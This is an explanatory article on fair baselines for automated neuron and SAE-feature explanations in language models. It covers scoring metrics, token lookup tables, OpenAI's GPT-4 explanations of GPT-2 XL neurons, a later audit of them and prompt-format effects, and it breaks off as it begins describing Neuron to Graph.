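# Fair baselines for automated neuron explanations, with and without language models

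## What a neuron explanation is and what a baseline has to hold fixed

Automated interpretability uses software to describe, in human-readable form, what the individual parts of a neural network respond to. Most of the work concerns language models, which contain far more internal units than anyone could examine by hand. Researchers collect passages that activate a unit and ask a second language model what they have in common. The answer is typically a short phrase such as "legal clauses", and researchers grade it by how well it predicts the unit's behaviour on other text.

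A description's grade means little without a point of comparison, which researchers call a baseline. A description that scores 0.6 out of 1 is impressive if a plain list of words scores 0.2 on the same test, but not worth the computing if the list scores 0.7. If a description written for some other unit also scores 0.6, we learn nothing about the description from its score. Claims about how well automated interpretability works therefore depend on which baselines researchers chose and whether they tested them on equal terms.

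### Neurons, features and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Part of each layer is a feed-forward network, which multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the entries in the middle. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, write the activation of neuron *j* in layer *i* as

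$$a_j = \mathrm{act}(\tilde{h}^i W_1^i)_j$$

where $\tilde{h}^i$ is the vector that enters the feed-forward network, $W_1^i$ is the first matrix and act is the non-linear function. The result is one number per token, and the neuron "fires" where that number is high. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model that several studies take as their test case, has 307,200 neurons.

Many neurons fire on several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to sum up in a phrase. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round this. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

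$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *b* is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature *i*, which is zero for nearly every *i*. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses dictionaries of up to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are non-zero at a time. Like a neuron, a feature gives one number per token, so the same methods of explanation and grading apply to both.

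Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the goal of an explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. This definition leaves out the activation's effect on the model's output, which can differ in meaning from the input that caused it. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, looked at features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, and found that the two differed in meaning for 70.7% of them. A low score on a test of inputs may therefore mean that the explanation describes the unit's effect on the output instead of what activates it. The baselines discussed here mostly concern explanations of what activates a unit.

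### The pipeline and the places where a language model enters

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure of explaining, predicting and scoring that most later work follows. Paulo and colleagues, for example, run the subject model, the one under study, over 10 million tokens of web text and record when each feature activates. For each feature, they give an explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description. A scorer, also a language model, uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The score measures how closely those predictions agree with the recorded activations.

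A language model can help choose or generate the evidence, write the explanation, and turn the explanation into predictions. A method that avoids using one at one step may still depend on one at another. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, replace the written description with a graph of token patterns, which is built by a program and outputs predicted activations directly. No language model writes or grades the explanation, but DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks, helps produce the evidence. It proposes substitutes for the important tokens, and the method keeps those that still activate the neuron. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a variant that replaces tokens with padding instead, which removes the need for DistilBERT. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, give the evidence step to an agent, a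 language model that runs its own experiments in a loop. It probes features with short snippets, whereas the usual pipeline scans a large corpus.

These differences matter when comparing two methods. A graph or a table of tokens outputs numbers directly, but a scorer has to convert a sentence into numbers, so the sentence's score also depends on the scorer. Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may come from the scorer's skill at matching patterns. A weak scorer can also fail to apply a good sentence and give it a low score. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 70B.

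### How an explanation gets a score

In the original test, the scorer acts as a simulator: it predicts an activation for every token of a test text. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_t$. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives it in the form that OpenAI's released code uses, with the tokens of all passages pooled:

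$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A perfect match gives *r* = 1, and predictions with no linear relation to the true values give *r* = 0. Multiplying all predictions by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change *r*, so a simulator that gets the pattern right is not penalized for getting the scale wrong.

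For 100 passages, Paulo and colleagues count about 497,000 input tokens for simulation when the simulator works token by token, against 17,000 for a simpler test called detection. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and uses the explanation to judge which of them activate the unit. In fuzzing, the test marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are what the explanation describes. An explanation that names the right token but misses the context it needs can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is a reason to run both.

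Detection and fuzzing produce yes-or-no answers, and four counts summarise them. Let TP be the number of items where the explanation predicts firing and the unit fires, FP the number of false alarms, FN the number of missed firings, and TN the number of items where both are silent. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

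$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Precision falls when an explanation is too broad, and recall falls when it is too narrow. Work on image models often uses intersection over union, TP/(TP + FP + FN), which always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. Balanced accuracy corrects for unbalanced test sets. In a July 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI tested each explanation on 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right on 71% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, no better than chance.

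All four counts depend on the activation threshold a study uses to decide whether a neuron fired. Feldhus and Kopf count any positive activation as firing, whereas Foote and colleagues set the threshold at half of the neuron's highest recorded activation. If an explanation predicts firing on a token that activates the neuron only weakly, the prediction is a hit under the first rule and a false alarm under the second.

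Metric names can also mislead. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) report detection and fuzzing as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item outranks a randomly chosen negative one. Their scorer answers only 1 or 0, so their AUC equals balanced accuracy. Their simulation score is less comparable than it looks, because they define it over tokens but, in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text.

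### A worked example: "don't stop"

Gao and colleagues recall a unit from the 2023 study that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" still scored highly.

Suppose a test text has 20 tokens and a neuron fires on two of them with equal strength, each time on "stop" after "don't". The broad explanation is "the word *stop*", and it predicts both firings. The narrow one is "*stop* in the phrase *please don't stop*", which occurs once, so it predicts one firing and raises no false alarms. With equal firings and yes-or-no predictions, the correlation reduces to

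$$r = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

If the text contains no other "stop", the broad explanation scores 1.00 and the narrow one 18/√684 = 0.69. If we replace four of the silent tokens with other uses of "stop", as in "bus stop", the broad explanation wrongly predicts activation on those four and drops to 28/√3024 = 0.51, while the narrow one stays at 0.69.

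| Test text | Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other "stop" | Broad | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No other "stop" | Narrow | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Four other uses | Broad | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Four other uses | Narrow | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Both halves of the table use the same neuron and explanations, but the choice of text reverses the ranking by correlation and by F1. Balanced accuracy still ranks the broad explanation first because it divides the four false alarms by all 18 silent tokens. In a 2,000-token text with the same two firings and four false alarms, the broad explanation would have a balanced accuracy of 0.999, although two thirds of the firings it predicted would be wrong.

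A token lookup table stores the average activation for each token and predicts that value wherever the token appears. Here its only non-zero entry is "stop", and correlation ignores scale, so it matches the broad explanation, scoring 1.00 on the first text and 0.51 on the second. The correct explanation, "*stop* after *don't*", scores 1.00 on both. All three tie on the first text, so that text can't show whether a description of context is worth adding.

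Many real test sets resemble that first text. Simulation scoring usually draws on a top-and-random set, which mixes the passages that activate a unit most strongly with passages drawn at random. The top passages would all contain "don't stop", and the random ones would seldom contain "stop". The top passages are included because a small random sample would probably contain no firings. Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate an SAE feature below 0.01%. However, this mix biases scoring towards recall, and Gao and colleagues expect the bias to worsen as features become sparser and more specific.

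Oikarinen and colleagues measured the bias by taking the correct labels for a unit, adding random false positives until the set had doubled in size, and checking whether each metric fell, as it should when an explanation is too broad. Correlation on the full data fell for 99.9% of units. On a sample of 25 top inputs and 25 random ones it fell for only 60%, and balanced accuracy fell for 54%. When they instead deleted half of the correct labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, precision fell for only 46%. F1, intersection over union and correlation on the full data passed both tests. The result also fits an earlier finding by Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, that even the GPT-4 explanations with the best simulation scores had high error rates.

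One remedy is to look for counterexamples on purpose. Random text rarely contains the near misses that show that an explanation is too broad, so EleutherAI tried taking counterexamples from features whose dictionary directions are close to that of the feature being tested. Their first version did not fully account for neighbouring features that fire together, and they reported its results only in an appendix.

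### Four kinds of baseline

The baselines in this literature fall into four kinds, and each needs different things held fixed.

A floor is the score of an explanation that carries no information about the unit. In theory that is a correlation of 0 or a balanced accuracy of 0.5, but researchers measure it because scores in practice can depart from chance, depending on the scorer and test set. EleutherAI gave their scorer random explanations. Chen uses shuffled explanations, each written for a different unit, and adds rules that answer from the way the test items were built, without any explanation. A shuffled explanation has the length and style of a real one, so if the items and the scorer stay the same, any difference in score must come from the match between description and unit. Paulo and colleagues use two floors for a test of what features do to the model's output. One assigns descriptions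 to real features at random, which breaks the link between description and feature. The other uses features from an SAE with random weights, which removes whatever the SAE had learned and so tests the features more than the descriptions.

Another kind of baseline, usually a token lookup table, carries information about the unit but takes little work to build. Whether the comparison is fair depends mostly on the evidence behind the table, because a table compiled from millions of tokens is a much stronger baseline than one compiled from a handful of passages. Foote and colleagues built theirs from the same ten passages per neuron that they used for their graph. *Pando* (2026), a comparison of interpretability tools, applies the idea more widely. It gives every agent the same ten labelled examples of a model's answers, and each agent that uses a language model gets at most one further channel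 of information. Simple methods without a language model, such as copying the answer of the nearest example, serve as calibration. Oikarinen and colleagues insist that the test text also be separate from the evidence, because a table could otherwise score well by storing the answers.

When the question is whether a new method improves on current practice, the baseline is a standard method. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares a research agent with a one-shot system, in which Claude Opus 4.1 receives a fixed batch of experimental results and writes its description in a single pass. The agent can choose its experiments and react to what it finds, so a difference in performance could come from better evidence or from the chance to revise. Van der Ben and colleagues isolate the explanation step more tightly by giving two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the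 same ten passages, instructions and scorer. However, the scorer was also Gemini Flash, so it may not have been neutral.

The remaining kind is a human reference, made up of descriptions that people write. EleutherAI point out that people do not write descriptions to pass a detection test, so a human score is not necessarily a ceiling. Their human reference was also small, with one person explaining 35 features while each model explained 350. Paulo and colleagues report that descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score about the same as a human's, but this does not show which descriptions a reader would find more useful.

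People can also judge explanations rather than write rival ones. Paulo and colleagues had human raters assess 81 descriptions against 700 passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. This agreement is reassuring only if the raters see the right text. Oikarinen and colleagues say that studies most commonly show raters strongly activating inputs and ask whether the description fits, and they prove that this measures only recall. For example, a rater who sees only "don't stop" would always approve the explanation "the word *stop*".

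## GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons against token tables and human writers

In May 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI released an explanation and a score for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and also acted as the simulator. The team compared the results with three baselines: the neuron's mean activation, a table of the average activation for each token, and explanations by human writers.

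### The evidence and the simulator

The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) shows the format, a long list with one token and its activation per line.

The activations in the list are whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 as the neuron's highest recorded value and negative values set to 0. When fewer than a fifth of the values are above zero, the prompt lists the non-zero tokens again on their own. *大语言模型的解释* ("Explanation of Large Language Models"), a set of Chinese study notes, reproduces a sample prompt about a town with a strong sense of togetherness. The tokens "together", "ness" and "town" have the values 3, 7 and 1, and all the others have 0. The sample explanation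 is "phrases related to community".

To score an explanation, the team gave the simulator the explanation and a new excerpt with the word "unknown" beside each token. The simulator assigns a probability $p_t(k)$ to each whole number *k* from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is the expected value:

$$\hat{a}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\, p_t(k)$$

If the simulator gives a probability of 0.7 to the value 0 and 0.3 to the value 8, the prediction is 2.4. An uncertain simulator therefore produces intermediate values.

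Five excerpts is very little evidence, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reuses the released data, reports that the five strongest excerpts gave the best scores. Adding more made no significant difference, and including weaker activations lowered the scores. This may partly reflect the test text. A top-and-random set contains the neuron's strongest excerpts, so an explanation scores better if it describes how the neuron behaves on those excerpts.

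The team also scored explanations on random text alone, where the average was lower. It added the top excerpts partly because firings are rare, and the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give another reason. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no short explanation, and the team wanted to know how well the method would work if that problem were solved. A top-and-random score is therefore a somewhat optimistic measure of how well an explanation covers a real neuron.

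### Replacing the neuron with its simulation

Correlation shows whether predictions follow the activations, but not whether they preserve what the neuron does in the network. The team tested this with a second measure, ablation scoring. They ran GPT-2 XL with the neuron's true activations replaced by the simulated ones, and measured how far the model's predictions of the next token moved. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

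$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text *x*, $m(x, n=s(x))$ is its output with neuron *n*'s activations replaced by the simulated ones, and $m(x, n=\mu)$ is its output with them replaced by the neuron's mean activation at every token. AvgJSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over tokens.

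The formula uses the mean as its baseline. A score of 1 means that the simulation left the model's output unchanged. A score of 0 means that it disturbed the output as much as the mean did. The explanation then adds nothing, since the mean is a single number that needs no explanation. The score is negative if the simulation disturbs the output more than the mean does.

Ablation scores rose with correlation scores on average but were much lower. According to *大语言模型的解释*, explanations with a correlation of 0.9 had an average ablation score of about 0.3 on random text and 0.6 on top-and-random text.

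Before comparing a simulation with the real neuron, the team rescaled it so that its mean matched the neuron's and its standard deviation was *r* times the neuron's. Its mean squared error is then $(1-r^2)\sigma_a^2$, where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the true activations and also the error from predicting their mean everywhere. With *r* = 0.9, the simulation removes 81% of the squared error. If the disturbance to the model's output grew in proportion to squared error, the ablation score would be 0.81. The measured ablation scores are much lower, which implies that the remaining errors fall disproportionately on tokens where the neuron's exact value matters to the rest of the network.

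Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute because every explanation requires extra runs of the subject model, so the team used correlation for most of their results. They also checked the correlation score against people's judgement, partly in case GPT-4 was writing explanations that only another copy of GPT-4 could use. Raters saw the same excerpts and activations as the simulator, ranked five explanations for each neuron, and tended to prefer the ones with higher scores.

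### A table of average activations

Many neurons in a language model respond to particular words, whatever the context. A sentence explaining such a neuron is unnecessary, because a list of tokens with a number for each would predict its activations just as well. The team tested this with a token lookup table.

We can work out how well such a table can do. Let $T_t$ be the table's entry for the token at position *t*. Within each group of identical tokens, the deviations from the group's average sum to zero, so the covariance of *a* and *T* equals the variance of *T*. The correlation is then

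$$\mathrm{corr}(a, T) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sigma_a \sigma_T} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_a}$$

If differences between tokens account for half of the variance in a neuron's activation, the table scores √0.5, or 0.71. No other prediction based only on the current token can score higher on the same text, so an explanation that beats the table there must be using the context. On new text the table does somewhat worse, because its averages for rare tokens come from few examples. It can also do worse on top-and-random text, where a token such as "stop" appears in the phrase that activates the neuron most much more often than in ordinary text.

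The token table and GPT-4's explanation differ both in the evidence they use and in whether that evidence has to be put into a sentence and passed to a simulator. To separate these differences, the team added a third condition, in which GPT-4 saw the top entries of the table and wrote an explanation of them. This summary draws on the table's evidence but, like the ordinary explanation, is a sentence passed to a simulator.

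Suppose, with invented numbers, that in some layer the table scored 0.40, GPT-4's summary of it 0.25, and GPT-4's explanation from excerpts 0.30. The table beats the explanation from excerpts by 0.10, but summarizing the table in words lowers its score by 0.15, which leaves the summary 0.05 below the explanation from excerpts. The excerpts would then be the better evidence, and the explanation from them would score below the table because it had to be put into a sentence.

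Some of the loss from table to summary occurs because GPT-4 received only the table's top entries. The simulator may also fail to apply a good summary. The third condition does not equalise the amount of text used to produce each explanation. Five excerpts contain 320 tokens, while GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 different tokens, so a table that covers much of the vocabulary must draw on far more text. A stricter test would build the table from the same five excerpts, as Foote and colleagues later did with their ten.

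The team plotted all three conditions for each layer. GPT-4's scores were low and fell with depth. Tables should work best in the early layers, which respond more to the form of single words, while later layers respond more to syntax and meaning. Many deeper neurons depend on context, which a table cannot capture because it gives a word the same value in every sentence. Pichat and colleagues list some of the team's examples, such as a neuron that fires on "together" only after "get", and another that fires on "had" only where the text describes something hypothetical.

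The table also helped the team find such neurons. According to the paper's credits, one team member discovered many non-trivial neurons, including some that respond to similes, by comparing explanations with token baselines. Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*, a copy of the notes that accompany OpenAI's code, links to a list of neurons that GPT-4 explained well from activations but not from tokens. These cases show that an explanation can capture something a table misses, but not how often this happens, because the team picked them for that reason.

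OpenAI also released the tokens with the highest average activations for each neuron, so later researchers can use those lists without running GPT-2 XL. Another set of lists requires no text and ranks tokens by multiplying each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, by the neuron's incoming weights. For a neuron in a deep layer, this method ignores how earlier layers change the vector.

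### Human writers and better units

Most explanations scored poorly, with an average of about 0.15. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but said most of these were not very interesting.

A low score could mean that GPT-4 is a poor explainer, that the neuron has no short explanation, or that the simulator cannot use a good one. Comparing GPT-4 with human writers helps separate the first possibility from the other two. OpenAI hired contractors to write explanations, and these scored higher than GPT-4's, which shows that GPT-4's explanations could have been better. But the human explanations also scored low in absolute terms, so a better explainer would not have solved most of the problem.

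Human writers lost their advantage in later work. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explained all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and reported an average score of 0.61 for their automated descriptions against 0.55 for human ones. Their system generated 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron, scored them all with a simulator and kept the best. A person who writes one description and never sees its score can't choose among candidates this way. The result shows that the whole system outscores a human writer on this measure, but it doesn't show that the model understands the neuron better.

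Bills and colleagues also tested whether using single neurons as the units made explanation harder. A neuron is one direction in the space of a layer's activations, and a weighted mixture of neurons might be easier to explain. They started from random directions in layer 10 and repeated two steps. First, GPT-4 explained the current direction and simulated its activations. Then they held the simulated values constant and followed the gradient to adjust the direction so that its activations correlated better with them.

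The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. Atkinson and Feucht note that 0.718 is higher than about 98.5% of the neurons scored. The same explainer and simulator can therefore score well on suitable units, so GPT-4's writing cannot be the only reason neurons score low.

The comparison between the two averages favours the directions, because the procedure changed each direction to fit its explanation but left the neurons as they were. The procedure also does not require GPT-2 XL to use the final direction for anything. The experiment therefore shows that directions with high scores exist, but not that they are better units for understanding the model. A fairer baseline would give ordinary neurons some of the same benefit, for instance by using the best neurons in the layer instead of the average one.

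Scores also depended on the subject model, dropping sharply for larger models and rising for models the team trained with activation functions that made neurons fire more sparsely. Later studies have disputed how far such results show that neurons in general are hard to interpret.

### An audit of the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues at Stanford tested the most promising part of the release, the neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, roughly 0.6% of the total, and drew 300 at random. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and nothing else.

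The researchers used two sets of sentences to test the two halves of this claim. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. If the neuron did not fire on one of them, the explanation was too broad. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and used GPT-3.5 to check whether that text fit the explanation. If it did not, the explanation was too narrow. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid and removed the faulty ones.

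The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. On average, a neuron did not fire on about a third of the phrases its explanation covered, and half of its firings were on text the explanation did not cover. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, whose explanation was four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

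Explanations paired with randomly chosen neurons as a control had an F1 of 0.00. GPT-4's explanations therefore contain information about their neurons, though the details are often wrong.

The explanations compare less favourably with the control in a second version of the test. The researchers selected several neurons whose explanations resembled the one being tested and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, to recognise the concept. They compared this probe with one trained on the same number of random neurons.

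| Neurons read by the probe | F1, neurons chosen by explanation | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the margin shrinks because the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. The control column also shows how much a trained probe can extract from randomly chosen neurons. With 16 neurons, the explanations produce a score of 0.73, which would look like the best result in the study without the control but is only 0.04 above it.

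The audit read the explanations strictly and counted any activation above zero as firing. This threshold favours the explanations on precision, since even a faint response to "Thursday" would have counted as a success, but penalises them on recall, since they also had to cover every faint response to something else. OpenAI had claimed only that an explanation with a score of 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour when it activates most strongly. The precision of 0.64 is therefore more damaging than the recall result.

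Among these 300 neurons, the F1 from the audit had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a neuron with a score of 0.95 is no safer a choice than one with 0.82. The original score could still be useful over its whole range, because every neuron in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, and even a fairly good measure would show a weak correlation within such a narrow band.

### How an explanation can score 0.8 and fail

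The original score came from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues use a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "years 2000 and 2001", to show why this is too few. Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. Yet the score suffers only if "2001" happens to appear in the test. If a share *p* of excerpts contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

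$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", this chance is about 0.5%, and in the other 99.5% of cases the faulty explanation can get a perfect score. This calculation excludes the top excerpts, which might mention both years. The audit generated phrases from the explanation, so about half of its test phrases would contain "2001".

Low recall has a different cause. Correlation gives much more weight to strong activations than to weak ones. Suppose that, across ten excerpts totaling 640 tokens, a neuron's activation is 10 on ten tokens, 1 on another twenty that are unrelated to the explanation, and 0 on the rest. A simulator that predicts 10 on the first group and 0 everywhere else gets a correlation of 0.99. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the explanation covers only ten of the thirty firings, a recall of 0.33.

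Researchers can disagree about which of these numbers matters. Those who want to know what a neuron is mainly for may be willing to ignore its weak activations. But weak activations may be far more common than strong ones, so anyone trying to predict when the neuron will affect the model's output can't ignore them without checking.

Vague wording makes the problem worse. More than 30% of the released explanations contain the phrase "related to". One describes "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza. Another describes "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which may or may not predict a response to 1995. A simulator has to interpret such wording, and a different reader may interpret it differently. Huang and colleagues conclude that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium for explanations.

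### Whether the explanations find neurons that matter

The audit also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that the model uses, by replacing activations on one input with those from another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, setting it to the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron had this effect, so they swapped groups. They chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), which together cover about 80,000 explanations. For each concept they used tasks that depend on it, such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb or naming a capital city. They ranked the neurons in a layer in three ways: at random, by how well GPT-4's explanations matched the concept, and by how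 strongly each neuron's activation was associated with tokens that express the concept. Then they swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all neurons, and counted how often the model's answer changed as expected.

GPT-4's 300,000 explanations were about as useful as random selection for choosing which neurons to edit. A simple ranking of neurons by token activations was much more useful. The explanations beat random selection only for numbers, where they still did far worse than the ranking. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80% of the effect.

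This comparison was also unequal, because the token ranking used activations on the test inputs, whereas GPT-4 was given only five excerpts of web text for each neuron and no information about the tasks. The random baseline had no such advantage, yet the explanations failed to beat it on most tasks. OpenAI had warned that its explanations cover only what a neuron responds to, not its effects. A neuron can respond to numbers in general without taking part in converting miles, and one that fires on full stops might be helping to predict a capital letter or count sentences.

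### The 2023 prompt as an opponent

The scoring method spread quickly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes simulation as a popular way to evaluate explanations in language models since 2023, and researchers were still rescoring a sample of 400 of the original neurons in 2026. The prompt also remains in use. Neuronpedia, a website that collects explanations of neurons and features, offers it as *oai_token-act-pair* and runs it with newer explainers such as GPT-4o.

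A new method that beats "the OpenAI method" may therefore have beaten the explanations GPT-4 wrote in 2023, the 2023 prompt run on a current model, or a modified prompt. Lee and colleagues showed how much this can matter by changing only the prompt. They kept the five excerpts but replaced the long list of tokens and numbers with four simpler formats. The most successful, called Summary, prints each excerpt as normal text and then lists the tokens with high activations. It uses an average of 959 tokens per neuron, compared with 2,338 for the original.

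They ran the prompts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers and scored the results with a third model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The average simulation scores on randomly chosen neurons were:

| Explainer | Original prompt | Summary prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0962 | 0.1249 | 0.0287 |
| GPT-4 | 0.1211 | 0.1238 | 0.0027 |

With GPT-3.5, the new prompt raised the score by 30%, slightly more than switching to GPT-4 did. With GPT-4, the difference between the two prompts was smaller than the standard error (0.004 to 0.006). Human ratings followed the same pattern. Five of the study's authors rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. With GPT-3.5, Summary received 4.31 and the original prompt 3.49. With GPT-4, Summary received 4.40 and the original prompt 4.37.

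The table makes it possible to test an unfair comparison directly. Suppose that someone presents Summary as a new method, runs it with GPT-4, and compares it with the original prompt on GPT-3.5. The apparent gain is 0.0276. When both prompts run on GPT-4, only 0.0027 of it remains, so about nine tenths of the gain came from the explainer. (The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tests used different random samples of neurons, so this share is approximate.)

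These results suggest that the 2023 prompt is a reasonable baseline when both methods use the same strong explainer, but a poor one when the explainer is weak. Choi and colleagues, who worked with GPT-4o mini and an even smaller model, also found that explainers had difficulty with the paired format. They instead put the important tokens in double braces within normal text. A fair test of a new method with a small explainer should therefore include at least one such simplified prompt. The effect tends to shrink as explainers get stronger, but it may not disappear for every model stronger than GPT-4.

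The choice of neurons can also favour one method. In a second test, Lee and colleagues used only neurons whose published score was above 0.35, and the original prompt with GPT-4 scored higher than Summary, 0.2284 to 0.2252. They point out that this sample is biased because the neurons were selected using scores from the original prompt and GPT-4. On randomly chosen neurons, that combination no longer scored higher than Summary.

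The second test also shows the danger of reusing published scores. Every neuron in the sample had scored above 0.35 in 2023, yet explanations from the same prompt and explainer now averaged only 0.23. Part of the drop probably comes from the different simulator. Some comes from selection, since a neuron is more likely to pass a cut-off when its score happens to be too high. GPT-4 had also revised the published explanations by proposing counterexamples and rewriting each explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. A researcher who runs only the prompt is therefore testing a weaker version of the 2023 method.

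The released activations also contain a small error. In August 2023 OpenAI found that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original. According to the notes that Ecosyste.ms copied, the values for GPT-2 Small, a smaller model in the same family, were off by a median of 0.009, and by more than 0.17 in one case in a thousand. This should rarely change an explanation, but a comparison should use activations from the same version of the model for both methods.

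Two studies that name the same prompt may have used different versions of it. In May 2025 Neuronpedia introduced a revised version, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, which instructs the explainer to write shorter explanations and leave out phrases such as "phrases related to". It also includes the output tokens that the unit promotes most, which is evidence the 2023 method did not provide. The other two changes affect only the wording of the explanations.

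The explainer can make an even bigger difference than the prompt. Neuronpedia shows two explanations of the same neuron in GPT-2 Small, both generated with the 2023 prompt. GPT-4 Turbo described it as "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5 described mentions of a particular basketball player, sequences of repeated numerals, and patterns that look like pictures made of text characters. Neither explanation has a score on the site, so the more detailed one is not necessarily better. But a study that used GPT-4 Turbo's explanation as its baseline and GPT-5 for its own method would be comparing two explainers as much as two methods.

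## Neuron to Graph: explanations built without a large language model

Foote and colleagues published Neuron to Graph in May 2023, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4's neuron explanations. The method explains a neuron with a graph instead of a sentence. A program records in the graph which tokens activate the neuron and what has to come before them, context that a token lookup table leaves out. The program then uses the graph to predict activations on new text, without a scorer.

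The subject model was a small transformer with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. It uses an unusual activation function, SoLU, $x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$, which makes the neurons in a layer compete, so fewer fire at once and each is more likely to respond to a single thing. Foote and colleagues chose the model for this reason, so its neurons should be easier to explain than most.

### From passages to a graph

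The evidence for each neuron comes from Neuroscope, a public database that lists the 20 passages from the model's training data that activate the neuron most strongly. Each passage is 1,024 tokens long. The program builds the graph from ten randomly chosen passages, and the other ten are used to test it.

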